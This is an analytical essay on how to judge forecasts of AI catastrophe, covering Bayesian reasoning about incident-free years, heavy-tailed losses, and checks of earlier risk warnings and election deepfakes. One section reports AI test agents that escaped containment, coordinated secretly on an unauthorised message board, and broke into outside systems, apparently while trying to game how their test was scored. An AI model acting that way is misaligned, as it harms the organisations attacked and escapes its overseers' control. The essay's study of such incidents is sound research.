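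A catastrophe would change opinion far more than a year without one does. It is 22 times as probable under a yearly chance of 2.2% as under 0.1%, so if one happened in the fifth year, belief in the higher risk would rise from 48% to 95%. Settling the question from the incident record alone would therefore take either a disaster or several more decades without one. That is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make a disaster more probable.

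Researchers also cannot treat four years without a catastrophe as support for the higher risk, because those years are weak evidence against it. Someone who initially gave the 2.2% figure only a 1% chance of being right would now give it 0.92%. A sceptic who had good reasons for doubt in 2022 has no reason to be less doubtful now just because the evidence since then is weak.

### Eighteen risks at once

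The MIT panel's figures make a stronger prediction when combined. Suppose that 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years, spread evenly over the period, and that they were independent, so that one happening would make no other more or less likely. The chance of avoiding all of them would be

0.9^(18/5) ≈ 68% for one year, and 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15% for five years.

The panel's forecasts run from late 2025 to late 2030, so about one of the five years has passed. Under this model, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is about two in three, so one such year hardly counts against the model, but five in a row would count seriously against it. Someone who started out evenly divided between this model and the view that catastrophe is extremely unlikely would give the model a 41% probability after one year without a catastrophe and 13% after five.

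Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined probability, and they do not claim an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. They warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, and some of the panel's categories also overlap.

If the risks overlap, a period without a catastrophe is more likely, because several of the probabilities refer to the same disaster. Suppose the 18 risks formed six groups of three, and the three risks in each group always happened together. There would then be only six separate ways for a catastrophe to occur, and the chance of five years without one would be 0.9⁶, or 53%. If all 18 risks described a single disaster, the chance would be 90%.

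Five years without a catastrophe could be either a surprise or the most likely result, depending on how much the forecasts overlap. This makes the forecasts hard to check, which is a fair criticism. A future panel could address it by also asking each expert for the probability of any AI catastrophe at all.

### Why ordinary incidents can miss much of the harm

A record full of small incidents can be a poor guide to the total harm, because some disasters are thousands of times larger than the typical one and can't be ignored even if they are rare. Statisticians call a distribution "heavy-tailed" if very large values are much more common than they would be for something like people's heights, where nobody is a hundred times taller than average.

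A power law is a simple example. With an exponent of 1, the chance that an incident causes more than a given loss x is proportional to 1/x, so incidents ten times as large are ten times as rare. The density of incidents of size x is then c/x² for some constant c, and the expected harm from incidents between any size a and ten times a is

∫ x × (c/x²) dx = c × ln 10.

The result doesn't depend on a, so every tenfold band of severity adds the same amount. The table shows an invented example that uses one typical loss for each band.

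| Loss per incident | Average number a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 million |
| $1 million | 100 | $100 million |
| $10 million | 10 | $100 million |
| $100 million | 1 | $100 million |
| $1 billion | 0.1 | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 0.01 | $100 million |
| $100 billion | 0.001 | $100 million |

A complete database would collect about 4,400 of these incidents over four years. The three largest bands account for 43% of the expected harm, but there would still be a 64% chance that none of the incidents cost $1 billion or more. In that case, a government that divided its budget according to the database would spend nothing on the events that cause almost half of the long-run losses.

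Some evidence suggests that computer-related losses follow this pattern or a worse one. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for cyber events that affected at least two organisations. They found four events that cost at least $1 billion and more than 150 smaller ones. The claims data didn't show the full economic losses, so they used the number of victims as a stand-in.

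The data didn't rule out a power law. Each tenfold increase in size made an event only five to seven times rarer, which gives an exponent of about 0.70 to 0.85. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists earlier estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. Below an exponent of 1, larger bands contribute more to the expected harm than smaller ones, and the average loss is infinite unless something limits the size of the largest event. If the incidents in the table became five to seven times rarer at each step, the three largest bands would account for 72% to 88% of the expected harm.

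But these are cyber events of every kind, not AI incidents, and no study appears to have fitted a power law or a similar distribution to the severity of AI incidents. *RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law to the number of news reports about each AI incident, which measures attention rather than severity. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) examines the severity of errors that 21 language models made in tests. For 17 of the models, severe errors were more common than a simple exponential decline would predict, which makes their distributions heavy-tailed in a loose sense. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21.

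The available data on AI incidents may not be good enough for a fit. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity ratings for 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and ten had the top rating of 5. The ratings rank incidents but don't give dollar amounts, so they can't show whether a top-rated incident was ten times or ten thousand times as costly as one rated just below it. Those ten incidents were also not necessarily catastrophes in the MIT panel's sense.

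The ratings are also uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial in which two experts rated the severity of the same ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A few mistaken ratings at the top of the scale could greatly change an estimate of how common the worst incidents are.

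A large database can therefore miss much of the expected harm when the tail is heavy, but this doesn't show that the AI databases do. If something prevented any AI incident from costing more than $100 million, the table would end at its fourth row and the database would have missed nothing important.

The cyber figures also give some support to the view that the MIT panel's estimates are too high. Henderson and colleagues calculate that an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion should happen about once in 206 years, which is a 2.4% chance over five years. The panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe over the same length of time. The panel's category also includes biological weapons and war, and the insurance claims mostly predate AI agents that can carry out attacks. Even so, these differences would have to raise the risk about ninefold to account for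 the panel's figure.

### When the systems keep changing

All the calculations so far assume that the yearly risk has been constant. This would be reasonable for asteroids, but companies replace their AI models every few months. The chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022 couldn't have broken into another organisation's computers by itself, as AI agents did during tests in 2026. The years without a catastrophe from the older chatbot are therefore weak evidence about the risk from the newer agents.

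Suppose the risk doubled every year. If the first year carried one unit of risk, the first four would carry 15 in total (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) and the fifth would carry 16. Four years without a catastrophe would then put almost no limit on the risk in the fifth, because a chance of catastrophe as high as 96% that year would still be compatible with that record at the 95% level.

The same assumption weakens the test of the 18 risks. If each still had a 10% chance over five years but most of the danger came near the end, the chance of a first year without a catastrophe would be 94% instead of 68%. Anyone who expected this pattern would have learned almost nothing from the past year.

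Nobody has shown that the risk of a catastrophe is doubling. More capable AI systems may be more dangerous, but they can also help defenders find security flaws, and people learn from accidents, as they did in aviation. An estimate of future risk based on past years could therefore as easily be too high as too low.

It is too easy to dismiss every year without a catastrophe by saying the next model will be different. People who think the past is a poor guide should say which new ability would make a catastrophe possible and roughly when they expect AI systems to gain it. If systems gain that ability and several more years pass without a catastrophe, those years should count fully as evidence against the risk.

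### Estimates that depend on an argument

Since the record settles so little, both sides rely on arguments about what AI could do, and any of these arguments may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for estimates of very small risks. When an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result is really the chance of a disaster if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

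P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

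Such mistakes happen even when experts know that lives are at stake. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15, because their model had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. A physicist who had co-written a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a chance of such a disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Any long argument in physics is far more likely than that to contain an error.

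An earlier accelerator had run for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be here to consider the evidence if it hadn't. The same problem arguably makes the absence of a catastrophe so far even weaker evidence about human extinction. It hardly affects the evidence about the MIT panel's catastrophes, because most people would survive an event that killed a million and could record it.

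The formula affects the two sides of the AI debate differently. A sceptic might argue that the chance of a catastrophe over five years is one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the full probability is about one in a thousand. A researcher might instead argue that the chance is 20%. If that argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if it is flawed, the full probability is about 10%.

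The sceptic's estimate has risen a thousandfold, from about 0.0001% to 0.1%, while the researcher's has halved, from 20% to 10%. The researcher's change is still much larger in percentage points, at ten compared with about 0.1. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubts about an argument lower extremely high estimates as well as raising extremely low ones.

The main weakness of the method is that someone has to guess the chance of disaster if the sceptic's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that few people have any idea what that chance is for the LHC. If the argument is wrong but the chance of catastrophe is still one in a million for some other reason, the formula changes nothing. The method gives good reason to distrust anyone who is 99.9999% sure that AI is safe, but it can't show that AI is dangerous.

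### Claims that no quiet record could refute

Critics also complain that forecasts of catastrophe are unfalsifiable. This is a fair complaint when a forecast says only that AI will cause a catastrophe one day. A forecast of a 2.2% chance each year can in principle be tested, but ruling it out at the 95% level would take 135 years without a catastrophe.

Under Bayes' rule, a precise forecast that comes true should earn more credit than a vague one, because it took more risk of being wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that the first AI catastrophe will come between 2028 and 2030, while another gives a 90% chance that it will come between 2026 and 2100, with every year equally likely. The second forecaster has given 2028 to 2030 only a 3.6% chance. If the catastrophe comes in 2029, the first forecaster should get 25 times as much credit. If those three years pass without a catastrophe,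 the first forecaster loses most of their credibility and the second loses very little.

A related worry is that any disaster, however improbable, could justify any precaution if it is imagined to be large enough. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. This is true, but a mugger could also claim a high probability, so it matters whether there are good grounds for the claim.

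*Big Bang, Low Bar* also points out that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on. People often have to act on rough expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the engineers were worried about a particular part on a particular launch, and their warning was much easier to check than most forecasts about AI.

A theory that predicts rare, enormous disasters may also predict smaller, more frequent ones, and Ord and colleagues suggest comparing those predictions with what has happened. For example, the claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing over a million people within five years implies a chance of about 2.1% a year. If deaths followed the power law with an exponent of 1, events with more than 10,000 deaths would be a hundred times as frequent, which means about two a year, or eight since ChatGPT's release.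 Nothing like that has happened, and even the highest estimate of drone casualties would account for only one or two of the eight.

So researchers can't use this power law to explain the absence of a catastrophe so far and also keep the 10% figure for deaths. They could reasonably answer that some catastrophes have no smaller versions. For example, an engineered virus might either die out after a few infections or spread around the world. But that answer relies on an argument about viruses rather than on incident statistics, and researchers who give it should be able to name the precursors (smaller events along the same causal path) they would expect to see first.

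The MIT panel's estimates can be tested sooner because the experts also gave probabilities for less extreme harm. According to Thompson's summary, each of the top risks has a 30% to 50% chance of causing at least "severe" harm, which starts at 100 deaths or $100 million in losses. If three such risks were independent, the chance that none would cause severe harm in the five years would be between 13% and 34%. A fair test would require the forecasters and their critics to agree beforehand on how to decide whether AI had caused the harm.

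## Which earlier warnings have become incidents

Some of researchers' earlier warnings are old enough to check, unlike the MIT panel's forecasts, which nobody can check until 2030. DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI are good tests because both came out before ChatGPT and before most of the incidents now in the databases.

### The ten risks DeepMind anticipated

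Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, called a risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if there was none yet but they thought it likely enough to deserve attention. An earlier version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), used both labels. Weidinger and colleagues expected more of the anticipated risks to become observed over time, but gave no dates or probabilities.

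The table lists the ten anticipated risks, with the kind of evidence that has appeared since and the year someone published it.

| Risk anticipated in 2022 | Later evidence | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring private facts about people | Experiment | 2023 |
| Code for cyberattacks | Attacks on real organisations | 2025 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Use by real scammers | 2025 |
| Surveillance and censorship | Work on a monitoring tool | 2025 |
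| Overreliance on human-like systems | Court case | 2023 |
| Exploiting trust to get private information | Experiment | 2025 |
| Nudging, deception and manipulation | Study of companion apps | 2025 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Payroll data, with the cause disputed | 2026 |
| Damage to creative economies | Study of freelancers' earnings | 2023 |
| Unequal access to benefits | Comparison of countries | 2026 |

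Warnings about malicious use have been confirmed most clearly. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In February 2025, OpenAI reported closing ChatGPT accounts, apparently run from Cambodia, that scammers used to write and translate messages for romance and investment frauds. It also closed accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for protests, apparently on behalf of the Chinese authorities. OpenAI's report is weaker evidence of surveillance than of fraud, because it didn't establish that anyone had used the tool to harm a protester.

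Evidence on privacy comes mostly from experiments. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich found in 2023 that GPT-4 could guess facts such as a person's home city or income from their Reddit comments, with up to 85% accuracy. In a 2025 study of 502 people by Xiao Zhan and colleagues, chatbots instructed to extract personal information got more of it than ordinary chatbots. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard found that companion apps already on the market used emotional pressure to keep users talking in more than a third of their replies to users who said goodbye.

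In the court case on overreliance, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Weidinger and colleagues had correctly predicted that people would trust chatbots too much, but they expected this to happen because chatbots seemed human. In this case, the lawyer who used ChatGPT said he had taken it for a kind of search engine.

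The three socioeconomic risks have shown up in statistics rather than as incidents. Xiang Hui and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in occupations exposed to AI got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less a month. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the global North and 14% in the global South used AI in late 2025. Weidinger and colleagues were more careful about jobs than their heading suggests, since they thought widespread unemployment was fairly unlikely in the short to medium term and worried more that the new jobs would be worse. Payroll and unemployment figures since then are compatible with that view but don't confirm it.

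Anyone who checked these three forecasts against incident databases alone would wrongly conclude that there was little evidence for any of them.

Nine of the ten risks now have reasonably clear evidence behind them, but a risk can count as "observed" without anyone being hurt. In 2022, the evidence that dangerous medical advice was an observed risk included a test in which a chatbot encouraged a fictitious patient to commit suicide. Some of the predictions were also safe to make. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that almost every new technology distributes its benefits unevenly.

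### The 2018 forecasts of malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made a riskier prediction, because its 26 authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. It considered technologies that were available or plausible within five years. It also gave a reason to expect such attacks. Generic fraudulent messages took little effort but seldom worked, while messages tailored to one victim worked better but took skilled labour. If AI did the tailoring, fraudsters could send the more effective messages without that labour.

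A later experiment supports this reasoning. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent test emails to 101 people. Of those who received generic messages, 12% clicked on a link, compared with 54% of those who received personalised messages written by human experts. The rate was also 54% for personalised messages that AI researched and wrote without help.

Brundage and colleagues also warned that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to fraudsters after a call from someone who sounded like his German boss, according to the company's insurer. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues also suggested that a chatbot might "eventually" pass for another person on a video call. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video meeting with people who looked like senior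 colleagues but were all fakes. Li and colleagues found several companies that had lost money to deepfakes of their executives.

Other forecasts came true later, came true only in part, or have not clearly come true. A fake video of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender appeared in March 2022, within the five years, but it was crude and fooled few people. Automated hacking took longer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work and a few of the attacks succeeding. There is no well-documented attack by a swarm of thousands of tiny autonomous drones. One of the report's fictional scenes, in which a terrorist hides a bomb in an office-cleaning robot to kill a finance minister, has not happened either.

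The drone swarm may not count as a mistake, because Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might prove impossible within five years. *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's press summary of the report, described it as forecasting rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade. On that reading, the forecast period still has more than a year left.

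Even a forecast with a firm date can be hard to check. In a survey that Brundage and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents at a hackers' conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. No well-known case occurred in that time, but some attacks may have gone unrecognized, because a victim usually can't tell whether software or a person wrote a fraudulent email.

Brundage and colleagues deliberately left society-wide risks out of the report, so its successes provide little evidence about those risks. They called mass unemployment and careless races between developers "real, important, and urgent" but beyond their scope. Researchers have therefore shown the most foresight about deliberate attacks on identifiable victims, which are also the harms that incident databases record best.

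### The election deepfakes of 2024

The 2018 list also included fake videos of politicians, and by January 2024 fear of them had spread well beyond AI researchers. With elections due in dozens of countries, experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

Election deepfakes did appear that month, when voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. But later studies found no election that deepfakes had clearly decided. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 pieces of AI-generated disinformation that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes collected by *Wired* magazine,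 found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections.

Two elections are harder to judge. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes, and his party later lost. Researchers who studied the case found too many other possible explanations for the loss to blame the recording. Romania's constitutional court mentioned undisclosed uses of AI when it annulled a presidential vote in December 2024, but the case was mainly about a coordinated campaign on TikTok, not deepfakes.

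These studies counted fakes and looked for obvious effects, but they had no control group and could have missed a small effect that mattered. If a fake persuaded one voter in 500 to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin between them would change by 0.4 percentage points. That would decide a very close election, but an ordinary opinion poll, with a margin of error of about three points, wouldn't detect it. People were right to expect election deepfakes, but there is no good evidence that deepfakes would decide results.

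### Harms that the lists barely mentioned

Both documents also contain little or nothing about two of the most serious harms now linked to generative AI: suicides after long conversations with chatbots and the mass production of sexual images.

In 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot about climate change. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died in February 2024 after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, and a 16-year-old in California died in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. Both teenagers' families sued. Their claims about what caused the deaths are allegations, and it is very difficult to know what would have happened to a troubled teenager without the chatbot.

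There is no reliable count of such deaths. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million users each week. Most of them may have been in distress before they used ChatGPT, and some may have got help from it, so the figure measures how many people could be harmed by a bad answer rather than how many have been.

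Weidinger and colleagues mentioned the elements of this warning: companion chatbots, users who credit a machine with empathy, and the test with the fictitious patient. But they put the test under medical misinformation and excluded uses such as psychotherapy chatbots from their scope. Someone who read the taxonomy in 2022 would have learned that people might trust chatbots too much, but would have had little reason to expect lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

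Sexual deepfakes are a clearer omission. None of the malicious-use report's scenarios covers them, although Reddit users were already putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos in late 2017, before the report came out. Weidinger and colleagues did not cover them either, because they considered only text. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, of which 96% were pornographic. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind a fake nude, it was built on a freely available model such as Stable Diffusion, which nobody can withdraw.

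The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron did better, discussing sexual exploitation at length in a 2018 paper on deepfakes. Brundage and colleagues had organised a workshop of security specialists, who thought mostly about threats to states, companies and public debate, and they conceded that people would invent malicious uses they hadn't foreseen. But sexual deepfakes already existed. If there had been a good record of actual incidents in 2018, it would have been a better guide than the experts' list.

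### AI agents that broke out of tests

The most serious incidents of 2026 were cases of AI systems pursuing their own goals. Researchers often listed this risk, but Rao and colleagues found hardly any cases of it in the AIID.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

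Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems.

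Hugging Face was one of several victims. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious program from one of the models had run on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

These incidents follow part of the path that researchers describe when they warn about losing control of AI. For that to happen, AI systems would have to exceed their instructions, escape their containment, cooperate without their developer's knowledge, and keep operating and gaining resources after people tried to stop them. In July, OpenAI's agents did the first three. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

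The harm was small by the MIT panel's standards. The known damage is breaches at a handful of organisations. Nobody has linked the attacks to a death or to losses close to $100 billion, and OpenAI could contain its agents once it knew what they were doing. About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join in. A reader in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, an online discussion of the report, quotes the reasoning of one of them, which judged the activity malicious.

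The agents' behavior also has a less alarming explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. A reader of Cotra's essay suggested that such systems are simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that secrecy and cooperation help them do it. AI researchers call a version of this problem "reward hacking", and Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described it in 2016 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The incident therefore supports their specific warning more than the idea that AI systems will want power. This is not very reassuring, though, because most arguments about losing control require only that systems pursue a goal without respecting the limits people set, not that they want power for its own sake.

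How much the incident should raise someone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe depends on what they expected. It disproves the view that agents would never act together against their instructions, but anyone who expected agents to break out and companies to stop them has seen roughly what they predicted.

The facts about the July attack are better established than those of most AI incidents, but they rest partly on OpenAI's cooperation. The outside investigators had six days on its premises. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. The reader who quoted the dissenting agent criticised OpenAI for restricting access and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run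 the models themselves, read complete records and interview staff. Without that access, outsiders can describe what the agents did but may not find out which part of the agents' training led to it.

### How often alarms prove false in other fields

Checking only the warnings that came true would make any group of researchers look accurate. Environmental and health regulation offers a comparison, because governments have acted on many warnings in those fields over many decades.

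The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner on regulatory false positives, cases in which a government took a precaution that later proved unnecessary. They examined 88 alleged cases and judged only four (4.5%) to be genuine: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight. In most of the other cases, the risk was real, the science was unsettled, the government had never regulated, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

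A false alarm can do damage. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and some of them developed a rare nerve disease linked to the vaccine.

Hansen and Tickner found only four real false alarms among 88 alleged ones, which shows that critics' lists of false alarms were unreliable. People who defend precaution sometimes cite this result as if it showed that warnings are nearly always right, but the review started with alleged false alarms rather than with all warnings. Governments might, for example, have made 1,000 precautionary rules, of which critics attacked 88, four with good reason. If the other 912 rules were all justified, the false alarm rate would be 0.4%. If a tenth of those 912 were also unnecessary but nobody had said so, the rate would be 9.5%.

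The choice of cases is also open to objection. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, an earlier paper on the same research, says that they came from the existing literature. That could bias the result either way. Critics of regulation may have picked the most embarrassing mistakes, in which case four is remarkably few, or they may have padded their lists with weak examples. Hansen also helped edit the European Environment Agency's report, and most of its other case studies are about warnings that governments ignored. Someone less sympathetic to precaution might have counted more of the unsettled cases as false positives.

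Definitions matter even more. Hansen and Tickner did not count a mistaken alarm as a false positive if the government never acted on it. *Pandemic Flu and Other Infectious Diseases Index* (2014), by a writer on risk communication, uses a looser definition, calling the scares over the H7N9 bird flu and the respiratory disease MERS "two false alarms in quick succession". Neither had become a pandemic, though both had killed people. The same writer says that an older strain of bird flu, which many experts had feared in 2004, hadn't caused a pandemic ten years later but still could.

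Most warnings about AI have led to no regulation, so by Hansen and Tickner's definition they could not be false positives, even if they were wrong. Chemicals that reach a regulator have also usually been through animal tests or studies of exposed workers, while the forecast that AI will concentrate power has been through no comparable testing. The review is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that experts' warnings are always false alarms, but it gives no usable estimate of how many AI warnings will prove false.

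### Vague warnings and warnings that work

Widespread use makes a vague warning almost certain to come true. If one in 10 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users suffered a particular kind of harm each year, there would be 80 cases a year, and a journalist would probably find one. A forecast that "AI could cause" this harm would count as correct, whether its author had expected 80 cases or 8 million. For most of DeepMind's anticipated risks, it is now more useful to ask how common and how serious the harm is, but the taxonomy contains no predictions about either.

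The opposite problem arises when people act on a warning, because they may prevent the harm it predicted. In February 2024 the American telecommunications regulator ruled that automated calls using AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent. OpenAI said ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the November election. If such measures kept deepfakes from mattering, the people who raised the alarm deserve credit even though their prediction didn't come true.

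Anyone can defend a failed forecast that way, so the defence needs evidence that a particular measure stopped people who would otherwise have done harm. The 250,000 refusals are weak evidence of this, because many of those users probably wanted a joke picture, and anyone determined to deceive voters could have used a free image generator that didn't refuse.

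## Whether attention to large-scale risks takes away from present harms

Warnings about large-scale AI risks, even accurate ones, can do harm if they draw help away from people whom AI is already harming. Critics made this accusation in 2023, when leading scientists and executives compared the danger of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Grunewald (2023) collected her remark and similar ones in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, and complained that hardly anyone on either side had looked for evidence.

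The accusation that large-scale risks distract from present harms is about extinction and similar catastrophes, not about society-wide risks in general. Grunewald lists job losses, environmental damage, surveillance and the concentration of power among the concerns of people who focus on present harms. If talk of extinction does take attention away from other subjects, the concentration of power may be one of them.

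"Attention" can mean what the public worries about, what donors fund and researchers study, or what governments put into law. One could change without the others. For example, voters might care as much as ever about biased hiring software while every new grant went to research on superintelligence.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's survival. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

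People who read the headlines about extinction rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. Their ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harm did not fall. These ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. In every group in the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

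In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction expected the impact of present harms to be 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that only just missed significance after the correction. In the third experiment, which had more participants and in which everyone answered questions about every kind of risk, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily be chance. The 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

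These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or fraud. They are a weaker test of whether the two subjects compete for attention, because participants could rate both highly. Someone might rate two charities nine out of ten and still give a whole $100 donation to one of them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, which are closer to a forced choice, but based their conclusion on the separate ratings. Their participants also saw the headlines only once, whereas newspaper readers may see years of coverage in which an extinction story takes the place of one about a wrongful arrest.

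Grunewald compared Google searches before and after the publicity about extinction from AI in spring 2023. Interest in algorithmic bias and copyright was higher afterwards. Grunewald then used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of the publicity from growing interest in AI generally, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The publicity seemed to reduce interest in copyright slightly and to increase interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, admits that the model is unrealistic and the evidence weak.

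Campaigners may even have a reason to talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern about AI rises when campaigns discuss jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they have a professional interest in the answer, but their advice suggests that warnings of extinction are not the only way to get people's attention.

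None of this evidence measures what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about Hoes and Gilardi's results, which do not show whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

### Money and researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues, who surveyed AI researchers about their worries, claim that the field of AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones that affect some groups more than others. The published research only partly supports this claim, since much of it concerns ordinary technical reliability. However, donations do go disproportionately to AI safety.

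According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online list of donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. The listed donors together gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and some grants appear twice because one fund passed money to another.

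The nearest equivalent on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. It promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the AI safety donors gave in 2025. By May 2026, its shared fund had announced only $8 million in grants and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The member foundations also make their own grants.

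The comparison leaves out spending by governments, universities and companies, such as the money banks spend on stopping fraud. The two sides also overlap. Humanity AI's work on democracy and labour concerns society-wide risks, and the OpenAI Foundation, which is on the AI safety list, includes AI's effects on young people among its priorities.

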